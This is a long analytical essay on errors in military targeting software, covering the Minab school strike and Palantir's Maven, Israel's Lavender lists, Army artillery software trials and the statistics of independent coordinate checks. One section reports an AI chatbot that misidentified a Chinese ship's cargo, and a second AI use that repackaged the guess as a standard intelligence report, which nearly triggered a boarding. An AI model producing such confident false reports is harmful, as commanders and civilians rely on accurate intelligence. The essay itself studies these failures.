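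Semafor's sources blamed humans, which contradicts the claim that an AI chose a school but fits well with Bloomberg's account. People failed to correct the database, ordered a list of 1,000 targets in a few days, and expected a program to do a check that nobody had assigned to it.

The stale record was the most basic of these failures. If someone had corrected the database in 2019, the school would probably not have been on the list, with or without Maven. Removing Maven without correcting the record might also have saved the school, since a slower staff would have prepared fewer targets, but only if the school was among those left out. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it simply copies what militaries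 already do.

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous officials. Officials from an intelligence agency, Central Command or a civilian-harm team would have reasons to stress different failures, and readers cannot tell who said what. The evidence is stronger for the old classification and the changes at the site, because satellite images show the changes and a preliminary US inquiry also blamed outdated data.

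### The check that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the features had already found some anomalies. Without the number of anomalies or false alarms, it is impossible to judge how well the features work.

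Their existence affects the argument about blame because it suggests that the staff had expected something that software could at least partly do, and that Maven had not been doing it. It also suggests that the school was not the only questionable entry, though an anomaly may be as minor as a misspelt name.

The new features can only compare information they can access. They might detect a playground in an image or a school on a public map, but they would not find a note in an unconnected system like the one the analyst used in 2019.

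Software checks could also change how carefully people look for errors. Suppose that 1,000 targets include ten with outdated records, and that reviewers working alone would catch four of them. If the software catches seven and the reviewers stop looking for others, the process catches more errors than before. If the software catches only three and the reviewers stop looking, it catches fewer. Nobody can tell which case applies without knowing how many errors each kind of check misses.

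Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The public knows about Minab because the missiles killed about 120 children in a school that was open that day. If an outdated record leads to a missile strike on an empty warehouse, there may be no complaint or investigation. One known error among 13,000 targets is therefore little evidence of how many outdated records the list contained. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools, so developers rarely supply them.

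### An unpublished inquiry and a war-crimes finding

The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the school as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

In March, Reuters reported that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the school strike, and the Pentagon moved the investigation to a higher level. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on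 purpose.

*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the strongly partisan outlet Crust News, relays an October report by Bloomberg. According to Bloomberg, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told staff that the Minab findings would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although the Minab report had been almost finished for months. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

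On 17 September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, because the United States had acted recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

Central Command had taken a narrower view after Kunduz, saying that people usually reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. Under the mission's reasoning, an attacker who knows that a record may be wrong and fires anyway can commit a war crime without meaning to hit civilians. According to the Asser Institute's analysis, the failure to take precautions was so apparent that it would be difficult to argue that the targeteers neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one.

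The officials' account makes it harder to accuse the people who reviewed the target of recklessness. If they were as confident in the classification as Bloomberg's sources say, they were not consciously running a risk, however poor their grounds. The charge fits senior officials better, if CNN's sources are right that they ignored warnings about old intelligence. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so its conclusions about what Americans knew must rest on other evidence.

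The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense" and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the Gulf News report, neither disputed the details of the school strike.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

Israel's army has used software to draw up lists of people to attack in Gaza. The best-known account is *'Lavender'*, journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

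According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would have been wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch very few of these errors, because a wrongly marked policeman or militant's brother would pass. Reviewing the entire list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours, which explains how the review could keep up with the software.

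Some of the errors resembled the one at Minab. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked people using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. The phone's position could be accurate while the record of who carried it was out of date. An analyst could have checked the Minab school well before the war because it had been in the same place for years, but a phone can change hands within hours.

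The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account and the army's could both describe the same software, since a database that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list. They conflict on how analysts used it, and Abraham's anonymous sources cannot settle that for every unit. Analysts would need evidence that had not gone into the rating to examine a target independently, and 20 seconds leaves little time to review it.

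### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders planned for armed personnel to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in September that the report was false, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

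Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that an analyst at the Hawaii-based Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials discovered the mistake when aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026).

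The false description at Minab was an outdated human judgement, whereas the description of the cargo was new and had never been true. The second use of AI made this error harder to detect because it presented a chatbot's guess in the format of an analyst's report, so an officer who would have doubted the chatbot's answer had little reason to question it.

The public accounts do not explain in detail how the officials caught the error about the ship. It was probably easier to catch than the error about the school. The ship was a single target, and stopping a Chinese vessel could have started a crisis with Beijing, so more people had reason to ask how anyone knew what was on board. A boarding party also takes time to arrive, and a commander can recall it. The Minab target was one of more than 1,000, and no one has reported that any doubt about it reached the people who launched the missiles.

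## How the software is built, tested and updated

Palantir added a check for outdated intelligence to Maven only after missiles had hit the school in Minab, and in 1991 the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after a Scud struck. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that the way armed forces buy software makes such late fixes likely. In his account, accidents follow when developers hear from users only at the end of development.

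### Hearing from operators at the end

US military software has typically followed the *waterfall* model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, testers try it, and the armed forces then issue it. Operators give their views only in the late stages, when changing the basic design would cost so much that officials often leave faults in place. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who warned about Patriot's automation, told Ding that an insect landing on an early version of the Patriot controls could change the settings. The Army issued the controls anyway because it had already paid for the design.

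Ding describes several ways this process can lead to accidents. Contractors who seldom meet operators design screens that people misread under pressure. They also fail to foresee how crews will use the equipment, as when Patriot's designers did not expect a battery to run for 100 hours. Known faults can remain because they have become too expensive to fix. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that found that 70% to 90% of the decisions affecting safety were made at the concept stage, before building began.

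Earlier studies of military accidents mostly relied on two other theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow's *normal accidents* theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event sets off the next before anyone can step in. In 1979, for example, US warning computers reported a Soviet nuclear attack after training data entered the system just as a circuit briefly failed. *High reliability* theory is more optimistic about preventing accidents. Its supporters point to groups such as US Navy aircraft carrier crews, which handle dangerous equipment safely by deferring to experienced operators and learning from mistakes.

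| | Normal accidents | High reliability | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of accidents | Parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw | Operators without enough training or experience | Developers who did not hear from operators in time |
| When people make the decisive choices | During design and use | After the system enters service | Often ten or more years before the accident |
| Whose choices matter most | The armed forces that run the system | The armed forces that run the system | Contractors and procurement officials |

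Ding objects that both older theories focus on what armed forces do with a system once they have it and leave out the companies that wrote the software. Military investigators wrote 153 pages on the Vincennes shootdown without naming RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis system.

### Three accidents and an airlift

Admiral Crowe wanted the Vincennes' screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had already pressed for a similar indicator in the mid-1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. RCA's managers had reasons to refuse. The screen had little spare room, operators already had a lot to read, and the width of the radar's beam could have muddled the calculation. They also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the written requirements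 in one meeting of a few hours.

Congress's auditors had doubts about Aegis testing before the shootdown. They published their report three weeks after it, but they had done the interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so hindsight is unlikely to have influenced the answers. They found that crews in the trials could work out roughly when an attack would come, from which direction and with what kind of weapon.

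Ding's best evidence on Patriot also predates the accident. Operational tests had shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003. Nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Ding concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits normal accidents theory better, because developers would have struggled to predict the phantom missile that led to it.

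His third case is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017. The collision killed ten sailors. In the mode the ship was using, several stations could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which one controlled which propeller. Sailors had been switching off the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The captain had grown used to running the system in its backup mode, partly because he did not understand all the automatic functions, and that mode removed some safeguards. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in equipment design when it modernised the controls. Crews it surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred physical levers.

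The McCain case fits poorly with high reliability theory, which values operators who work around a bad procedure. The captain did so, and it made the ship less safe. But investigators also found that the crew were exhausted and poorly trained on the system, which the theory can explain.

The fourth case had a better outcome. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul, and the US Air Force planned the arrivals and departures with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. Kessel Run's developers work in short cycles and collect comments from users in each one. When there were more flights than the tool could handle, it began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours the team had added computing capacity and fitted more missions onto each screen. They tried the changes on a separate copy first, while liaison officers told them what the planners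 needed. Kessel Run had replaced a Lockheed Martin project to modernise the Air Force's software. That project still had little contact with users ten years after officials had set the requirements.

Tracing a case in this way can show that a design decision contributed to an accident. Jaffe asked for the missing indicator more than ten years before the Vincennes crew needed it, and neither bad luck nor poor training explains why it was missing. Ding also chose accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate the rival theories, which made his test harder.

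The cases cannot show how much the development process changes the risk. If, for example, nine in ten US military systems of the period were built with a waterfall process, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall systems 73% of the time (0.9³), even if the process made no difference to safety. A proper comparison would also need waterfall systems that never had a serious accident and frequently updated systems that did, and Ding examines neither.

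Kabul is Ding's only example of the alternative, and it covers one 17-day operation. Much of the evidence comes from the Air Force and Kessel Run's own staff. The tool scheduled aircraft and did not aim weapons, and Ding notes that the worst outcome would probably have been a plane without a tanker to refuel it. He also doubts that continuous updating suits the highest-stakes systems, such as nuclear command and control.

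### Replacing AFATDS

The US Army is now trying something close to Ding's remedy on its artillery software. It presents the change mainly as a way to gain speed, which Ding says is how the Pentagon usually describes such methods.

The Army began developing AFATDS in 1989, according to *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software* (Demarest, 2023). Its successor, the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), is supposed to come from several companies instead of one. Kress and Castillo explain that AFATDS is a single large block of code, so updating it takes a long time.

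In July 2024 the developers gave AXS to soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division who had never seen it and asked them to create a target and add units without instructions. The soldiers commented on more than 40 points. They wanted a search function, menus in alphabetical order and colours that made targets easier to see on the map.

Usability testing gives soldiers the early contact that Ding recommends, and it should prevent some misreadings like those on the Vincennes. It is much less likely to expose a wrong datum or a height that defaults to zero, because soldiers can report only what they notice, and no shell lands in the wrong place during the test to reveal the error.

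AXS is one application within Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network meant to replace the Army's separate systems for artillery, logistics, intelligence and airspace. All NGC2 applications share one store of data, which the Army calls the data layer. This could help avoid the problem seen at Minab, where an analyst's warning sat in an unconnected system, but it could also spread one wrong record to every application at once.

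### From one howitzer to a division

The 4th Infantry Division first fired with AXS in September 2025, in an exercise called Ivy Sting 1 at Fort Carson, Colorado. Heininger (2025) reports in *‘It’s about lethal formations’*, an Army article, that the software arrived on a Sunday night and that soldiers trained on it and fired with it the next day. Four months earlier, according to the U.S. Army, AXS had already sent a complete mission to a rocket launcher, which went through the firing sequence without launching.

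A Breaking Defense reporter who visited the exercise described a narrow test in which the division used AFATDS and AXS against one target each. Officials said they wanted to validate the system, not stress it. In rehearsals days earlier, soldiers had spent more than two hours on a fault in how AFATDS counts days. *From Vietnam to the future* (Rogers, 2025) reported that the division also invited a Vietnam veteran that week to fire a ceremonial last AFATDS round.

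At Ivy Sting 2 in November, the division had three guns and was using the eighth engineering release of AXS. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a press briefing transcript, the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dana Lafarier, said the ninth release, due that month, would handle every mission an artillery unit needed. In December, AXS still could not calculate all the missions in Ivy Sting 3. The Washington Times (2025) reported that one soldier called the result an "admin shoot", meaning one done to meet a formal requirement. Major General Ellis, the division's commander, said the code had not been due until January.

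By that account, AXS failed in a fairly safe way, because a crew that gets no answer knows it has a problem. The exercise also showed how much AXS depends on old programs, since its weather data came from a system more than 15 years old that was hard to connect securely.

At Ivy Sting 2 the division also used software that recognises targets in drone video. Soldiers trained it for a week on wrecked vehicles on the firing range, then used it to find a tank there. Ellis acknowledged that they more or less knew where the target was. Joe Welch, the civilian leading NGC2, argued that even false detections save time because soldiers can quickly reject them instead of searching everywhere. Warden and colleagues' headset experiment gives reason for caution about that claim, since nearly everyone who received a wrong arrow followed it.

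Welch also said that soldiers' responses to the software's suggestions would help train it. If soldiers accept a wrong suggestion because they trust the software too much, the software could learn to repeat the mistake.

The trials then grew quickly. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that Ivy Sting 4 linked six artillery pieces, and that one squadron kept working after losing its connection to the division's cloud. In May 2026 the division took two brigades into an exercise called Ivy Mass. The Army's own account, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), describes a "red team" that attacked the network with hacking and jamming, but does not report the results.

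The hardest trial was Project Convergence, ten days in the Mojave Desert in July 2026 with about 10,000 participants and a live opposing force. In *Army leaders* (2026), the U.S. Army announced afterwards that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force, although Ellis called it "functional but not optimized". DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days of observation and dozens of interviews, reported that soldiers found the live location tracking and some AI applications useful. Soldiers also reported that equipment overheated, and some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections failed fairly often, they said, and some applications did not display all the data they needed.

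Missing data is the most worrying of these faults for fires. An overheated radio is easy to notice, but an officer may take a gap on the map to mean that nobody is there.

The Army went ahead and gave Anduril, the defence company leading the data layer, a contract worth up to $1.8 billion, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). The company expects I Corps, which commands Army forces in the Pacific, to have the system by the end of 2027, as Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps* (2026) reports. In December 2025, before the contract, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Congress was considering holding back half the program's funding until it had proof that the system worked.

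### The security warning

On 5 September 2025, ten days before the first live fire, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memo. Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what, follow what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not assessed some of the outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed to be examined.

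The missing log matters for investigating wrong coordinates as well as spying. If a shell lands in the wrong place, investigators need to know who entered the target's position and whether anyone changed it. Crews could not have found such weaknesses by firing, just as Ukrainian gunners could not tell an altered copy of their howitzer app from a clean one by its accuracy.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities, and Brigadier General Shane Taylor told Army Times that the Army had cut the risks to "an acceptable level" after the first exercise. The Army and Anduril thus accepted that there had been problems, but neither gave figures for any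 that remained, and both had an interest in the program continuing.

Security teams were scanning new software continuously by August 2026, and officials were reviewing each application before soldiers could use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Welch said in November 2025 that the Army could approve a new application in days, down from almost a year. A shorter review gets fixes to soldiers sooner but leaves less time to find faults that the scans do not cover.

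### Enthusiasm and accuracy

Soldiers plainly like the new software. A lieutenant told Heininger that nobody needs "a Ph.D. in 1990s computer science" to understand it, and Ellis said that a sergeant major had withdrawn his retirement papers to keep working on it. Much of this praise reached the public through commanders, Army publicists or vendors. It also comes from a division that helped to shape the product. Several widely repeated claims are about speed or progress and say nothing about where shells landed:

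| Claim | Who made it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| AXS is "10 times faster" than AFATDS | Soldiers in the 2024 usability test, in Kress and Castillo | Impressions from a test session |
| Preparing a strike takes seconds instead of up to 20 minutes | An officer of the division, in The Washington Times | Time to check the airspace, friendly troops and weapon |
| The division fired 26 live missions with AXS in September 2025 | Anduril, in BNN Bloomberg | Number of missions |
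| Ivy Sting 3 met 11 of 13 critical objectives | The division, in The Washington Times | Progress against the exercise's goals |

A division officer quoted in Osborn (2026), *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, said that calls for fire now move with "more fidelity and accuracy than before". He gave no distances, and he may have meant the accuracy of the data rather than the shells.

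Even if all 26 of Anduril's missions put their shells where they should have gone, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one mission in 500 has such an error would take about 1,500 missions in a row without one. An army can't fire that many for a test, but it can run stored missions through both programs and examine every case where the answers differ. This would catch errors in calculation and in converting between grids, but not a target position that was wrong from the start.

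The closest thing to an independent result comes from the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which belongs to the Army but does not develop the software. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarises the command's report on an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026. The testers found progress in the AI applications and in sharing data with allies. They judged the communications resilient, though not fully stressed, and left a fuller study of vulnerabilities to later events. GAO itself criticised the Army's planning. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but had no schedule showing when each unit would be equipped and no estimate of the total cost. Neither GAO's summary of the test findings nor its own criticisms include a measure of how often a fire mission reached the gun with the wrong coordinates.

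### The Mortar App and the cost of change

In March 2026 the Army approved the Mortar App for all its mortar units after six years of development and about three of testing. According to Daniel Terrill, a contributor to Military Times, the app runs on Android phones and tablets and replaces programs that entered service in 2003 and 2004. It was first released in 2023 and is now in its fourth version. The developers kept the old programs' sequence of steps, and soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division learned to use the app with little training.

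The same Army centre in New Jersey develops AXS and the Mortar App, so the difference in pace is not due to one having more careful developers. Mortar software computes firing data for one kind of weapon, while AXS has to handle rockets and howitzers and exchange data with much of the division. The centre's staff report in *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* (Arnold, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) that they release new AXS functions every three months and test them automatically.

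The mortar team now runs the tests that check whether its software works properly with other Army systems, which an outside agency used to do. Bringing these tests into the team's own schedule saves time and money. But developers who test their own work may repeat their assumptions, such as which datum an incoming position uses, and an outside tester is more likely to question them.

The case for frequent releases is strong because quick fixes reduce crews' need for workarounds. In November 2025 Ellis said that soldiers who reported a problem with AXS could see it fixed the next day, whereas they had once waited six months.

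Each release can also turn a crew's habits into mistakes. Suppose a program always places shells 50 m short and a crew has learned to add 50 m. If an update fixes the fault and nobody tells the crew, their next shells will land 50 m too far. The Navy's review of recent ship accidents, including the McCain collision, criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators who were used to older equipment. A new menu or default value can cause the same problem even when the calculation has improved.

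Updates also weaken the evidence behind a crew's trust. If a crew learns the results of 60 missions between releases and finds no serious errors, the true error rate for that version could still be as high as about 5%. Over a year with four releases, 240 clean missions would lower that upper limit to about 1.2%, but only if none of the updates had affected accuracy. Automated tests can support that assumption for the calculations they cover, but they are a poor guide to whether a tired operator will misread a new screen.

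Developers can reduce this problem by releasing fixes quickly and saving changes to menus and defaults for less frequent releases that come with training. The Mortar App's familiar steps also helped, and the 4th Infantry Division could ask the developers in person what had changed. Officials and vendors told DefenseScoop that they expected the next units to adopt NGC2 faster than the first two divisions did, so soldiers in those units will have fewer exercises in which to learn how the software behaves.

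## Checks that catch a wrong coordinate before firing

New users of a fire-control program can catch some bad coordinates, even before they know how the program behaves, by checking each one against something else, such as a map. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a rocket aimed at an Iraqi artillery battery flew into a densely packed neighbourhood because one digit of the target's grid reference was wrong, as a reporter who was in the US 3rd Infantry Division's artillery headquarters recalls in *Is A Mistake Free Sensor-To-Shooter Link Possible?*. Officers there were following the rocket's track on a screen and saw the error on the map when it was too late to stop the rocket. Plotting the target on that map before launch might have prevented the strike on the neighbourhood.

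### What each check can find

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the grid back | Digits that someone misheard or mistyped on the way | Any error the sender had already made |
| Computing the settings a second time | Arithmetical slips, a wrong charge | A wrong grid reference |
| Comparing the entered height with the map | Missing heights, and some shifted positions in hilly country | Shifted positions on flat ground |
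| Finding the target on imagery | Errors from receivers, datums and typing | The wrong building, or one newer than the image |
| Plotting the aim point against friendly and protected sites | Errors that land near a recorded site | All other errors |
| Watching the first round land | Nearly any fault that moves the impact | A target that someone should never have chosen |

A read-back is quick, but it checks only that the coordinate was passed on correctly, not that it is the right one. At Kunduz the navigator read the grid back correctly, and this did not prevent the error. In Afghanistan in 2001, a correct read-back would have matched the controller's receiver, which was showing his own position. A read-back can catch more errors if it includes the datum and format, since the ship that missed by 527 m in the Gulf had every digit right.

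A second computation tests only the arithmetic if the second operator copies the grid, height and gun position from the first screen. Reading the height off a map instead can also catch a height field that defaulted to zero.

Height can also expose a wrong position if the observer measured it instead of looking it up at the same grid reference. If the ground rises 10 m for every 100 m, the map height of a target plotted 300 m too far uphill will be 30 m above the measured height, which is enough to notice. On a plain that rises 0.5 m for every 100 m, the same mistake makes a difference of only 1.5 m.

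An analyst can refine a location by finding the target in an image whose positions are accurately known and measuring it there. This gives better coordinates than the observer's, but only if the analyst picks the right object. The fire support officer Josh McLaughlin described how this went wrong in Iraq in 2008, when soldiers taking fire from a mosque asked for a 500-pound bomb on it. His team ran the grid through its targeting systems several times, compared it with the soldiers' description of the building and found a match.

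An F-16 was on its final run when higher command called off the bomb. McLaughlin then watched the soldiers clear a different mosque from the one his team had "seemingly confirmed a dozen times over". Several nearby mosques fitted the description, and one was too new to appear on the team's latest imagery. The description was separate evidence but too general to distinguish the mosques, and checking it repeatedly against the same old imagery gave the same wrong answer each time.

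Plotting the aim point catches a smaller share of errors, but they include some of the worst. Suppose a town of 20 km² has ten protected sites and the software warns about any aim point within 250 m of one. The ten circles cover about 2 km², so if a fault moved a coordinate to a random point in the town, it would trigger a warning about one time in ten. The check works only if somebody has recorded the site and loaded the list, and the gunship over Kunduz did not have the list. Recorded friendly positions also go out of date as soon as a patrol moves.

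The first round tests the whole chain, including faults nobody has thought of. But it may kill someone before the crew sees the error, and a crew that fires a single guided shell or bomb cannot correct its aim.

### Why independence matters more than repetition

Suppose that one mission in 10,000 carries a coordinate that a fault has shifted by several hundred metres. If the receiving crew reads the shifted number back, the sender confirms it, and the rate is still 1 in 10,000. If the crew compares it with separately measured data and this check misses 5% of the shifted coordinates, the rate falls to

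1/10,000 × 0.05 = 1/200,000

US forces flew or fired about 13,000 missions against targets in the first month of the Iran war. That many missions would produce 1.3 shifted coordinates on average at the unchecked rate, and 0.07 at the checked rate.

Few checks are completely separate from what they test. Two computers may use the same terrain model, and two analysts may use the same satellite image. If some of the errors affect the check as well as the original coordinate, the check cannot find those, however well it finds the others:

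| Share of errors that also affect the check | Missions with an undetected error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 69,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 11,000 |

A second computer that runs the same code, or takes its targets from the same database, belongs near the bottom of this table. Adding checks hardly helps if they share a weakness. If 10% of errors get past every check, two checks that each miss 5% of the rest leave an error in one mission in 98,000, and a hundred such checks could not do better than one in 100,000. Two checks with no shared weakness would leave an error in one mission in 4 million. A commander with ten minutes of staff time would do better to use it on one new source of data than on checking the same data a third time.

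Two programs written by different people can still share a mistake if both follow the same requirements. Leveson argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that in most software-related accidents the software works exactly as specified. One of the paper's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the engines 40 m above the ground. A second computer built to the same specification and reading the same sensor would presumably have made the same mistake.

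The main program and the program that checks it may also contain the same mistake if programmers used one AI model to write both. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes Pentagon rules, in force since 8 September, that treat AI-generated code as unverified input. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models they used, so a tester could check whether the same one helped write both programs.

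### What the screen could show

Some errors would be caught before these checks if the program made them visible. When a target has no height, the program can stop and ask for one, or it can fill in a height from a terrain model and label it as its own estimate. Stopping takes seconds on every such mission, but operators soon accept estimates out of habit, so the choice depends on how good the terrain model is.

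Harel proposes that the satellite receiver that caused the 2001 bombing should have no default mode, give an alarm when the mode changes by itself, and keep a notice on the screen for as long as the mode doesn't suit the task. For the notice, the equipment would need information about the task, and Harel concedes that this works only if a computer manages the whole fire mission. The controller's handheld set was not part of any such system, but a label beside the digits, such as "your own position", would not have needed one.

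A map can just as easily omit how uncertain a position is and how old its label is. A circle around the target symbol could show how exact the position is, much as the fading symbol in the Canadian experiments showed how reliable the rifle-mounted aid was. But the circle can mislead, because a receiver that accepts false satellite signals may report a small error for a position that is hundreds of metres off. A date beside each label in the target file would have shown the reviewers of the Minab school how old the classification was, if Maven did not already show it.

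Harel's broadest proposal is that, before firing, the supporting unit tell the unit that asked for help where it intends to shoot. The requesting unit then either confirms that the point suits its needs or raises an objection. He developed the argument partly from a 1990 accident at Tze'elim, an Israeli training base, where an artillery shell killed five soldiers and wounded ten. The exercise had two stages, each with its own target. According to Harel, the artillery officer with the front unit sent the command code for the first target after the unit had already occupied that position. The safety authorities then hesitated over how to put the new check into the rules, and a second accident followed at the base in 1992, before the revised guidelines of 1993 included the check. Harel gives no accident figures for the years since, so the effect of the change is unknown.

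Whether a check catches a wrong coordinate depends heavily on the form of the message. If the shooters at Tze'elim had simply repeated the code, the officer would have heard the code he had just sent. He would have been much less likely to accept a mark on a map on top of his own unit. The B-52 crew in 2001 could likewise have exposed the error by stating how far the aim point was from the controller. Over Kunduz, the controller could not see the building that the crew described, so only the digits would have helped him. A message with both the digits and the distance and direction from the requester would cover all three cases, and software could add the distance automatically.

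### Haste, false alarms and routine approval

A battery that must leave within seven or eight minutes cannot wait for an analyst to search satellite images, but software can compare two stored positions or plot an aim point almost instantly. Units can therefore run those checks on every mission and save the slow ones for planned targets and missions that the fast checks flag. They can also verify datum settings, gun positions and protected-site lists before the first call for fire. Time pressure explains fewer errors than it seems to, since the gunship crew at Kunduz had more than an hour.

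Frequent false alarms teach crews to dismiss warnings, and how many there are depends heavily on where the designers set the threshold. Suppose that an observer and a drone each measure the target's position, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 30 m both north–south and east–west. The difference between the two positions then has a standard deviation of √(30² + 30²), or about 42 m, in each direction. If both measurements are sound, the chance that they lie more than *d* metres apart is

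e^(−d²/3,600)

The table applies this to 10,000 sound missions, and also gives the chance of catching a fault that has moved one of the positions by 300 m:

| Warn when the positions differ by more than | False alarms in 10,000 sound missions | Share of 300 m faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 620 | Practically all |
| 150 m | 19 | Practically all |
| 200 m | Fewer than 1 | About 99% |
| 250 m | Practically none | About 90% |

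A 200 m threshold would very rarely give a false warning, yet it would catch nearly all the 300 m shifts and practically all the larger ones that datum and format mistakes often produce. It would miss an 80 m error, which can still put a shell on the wrong house. The check also requires a second measurement, which crews don't have on many missions. If jamming raised the drone's error to 100 m, warnings would return on about one mission in six. Those warnings would be justified because the position would have become unreliable, but a crew in a hurry might treat them as another fault to work around.

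Human approval can become a habit in the same way. When bad coordinates are rare, a careful officer and one who presses the button without looking will usually both have records of hundreds of approvals and no mistakes. A commander cannot tell from those records which officer to rely on.

Careful people with plenty of evidence can also approve fire on the wrong place. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and machine-gunners may well have seen the same movement, in which case the second report added little to the first. The intercepts could have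 been accurate about the enemy's intentions without showing that these figures were enemy fighters.

Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine decide to kill in close combat, where soldiers have to judge what people intend. The first point matters more for catching a wrong coordinate, because a computer can compare a friendly patrol's reported position with the aim point on every mission without judging intent. Software that only repeated the agreement among reports would have made Ramos more confident without making him safer.

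### What the rules require

The main US policy on weapons that act partly by themselves is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers *autonomous* weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and *semi-autonomous* ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unguided munitions and systems that are not weapons.

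Many targeting aids seem to fall outside the directive. Software that ranks targets for staff to consider, as Maven does, is probably not a weapon system by itself. Artillery software is a less clear case. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions that fire-control software can perform, such as cueing targets to operators and deciding when to fire, but ordinary howitzer shells are unguided. The directive's rules apply much more clearly to Patriot, whose automatic mode can fire unless an operator intervenes.

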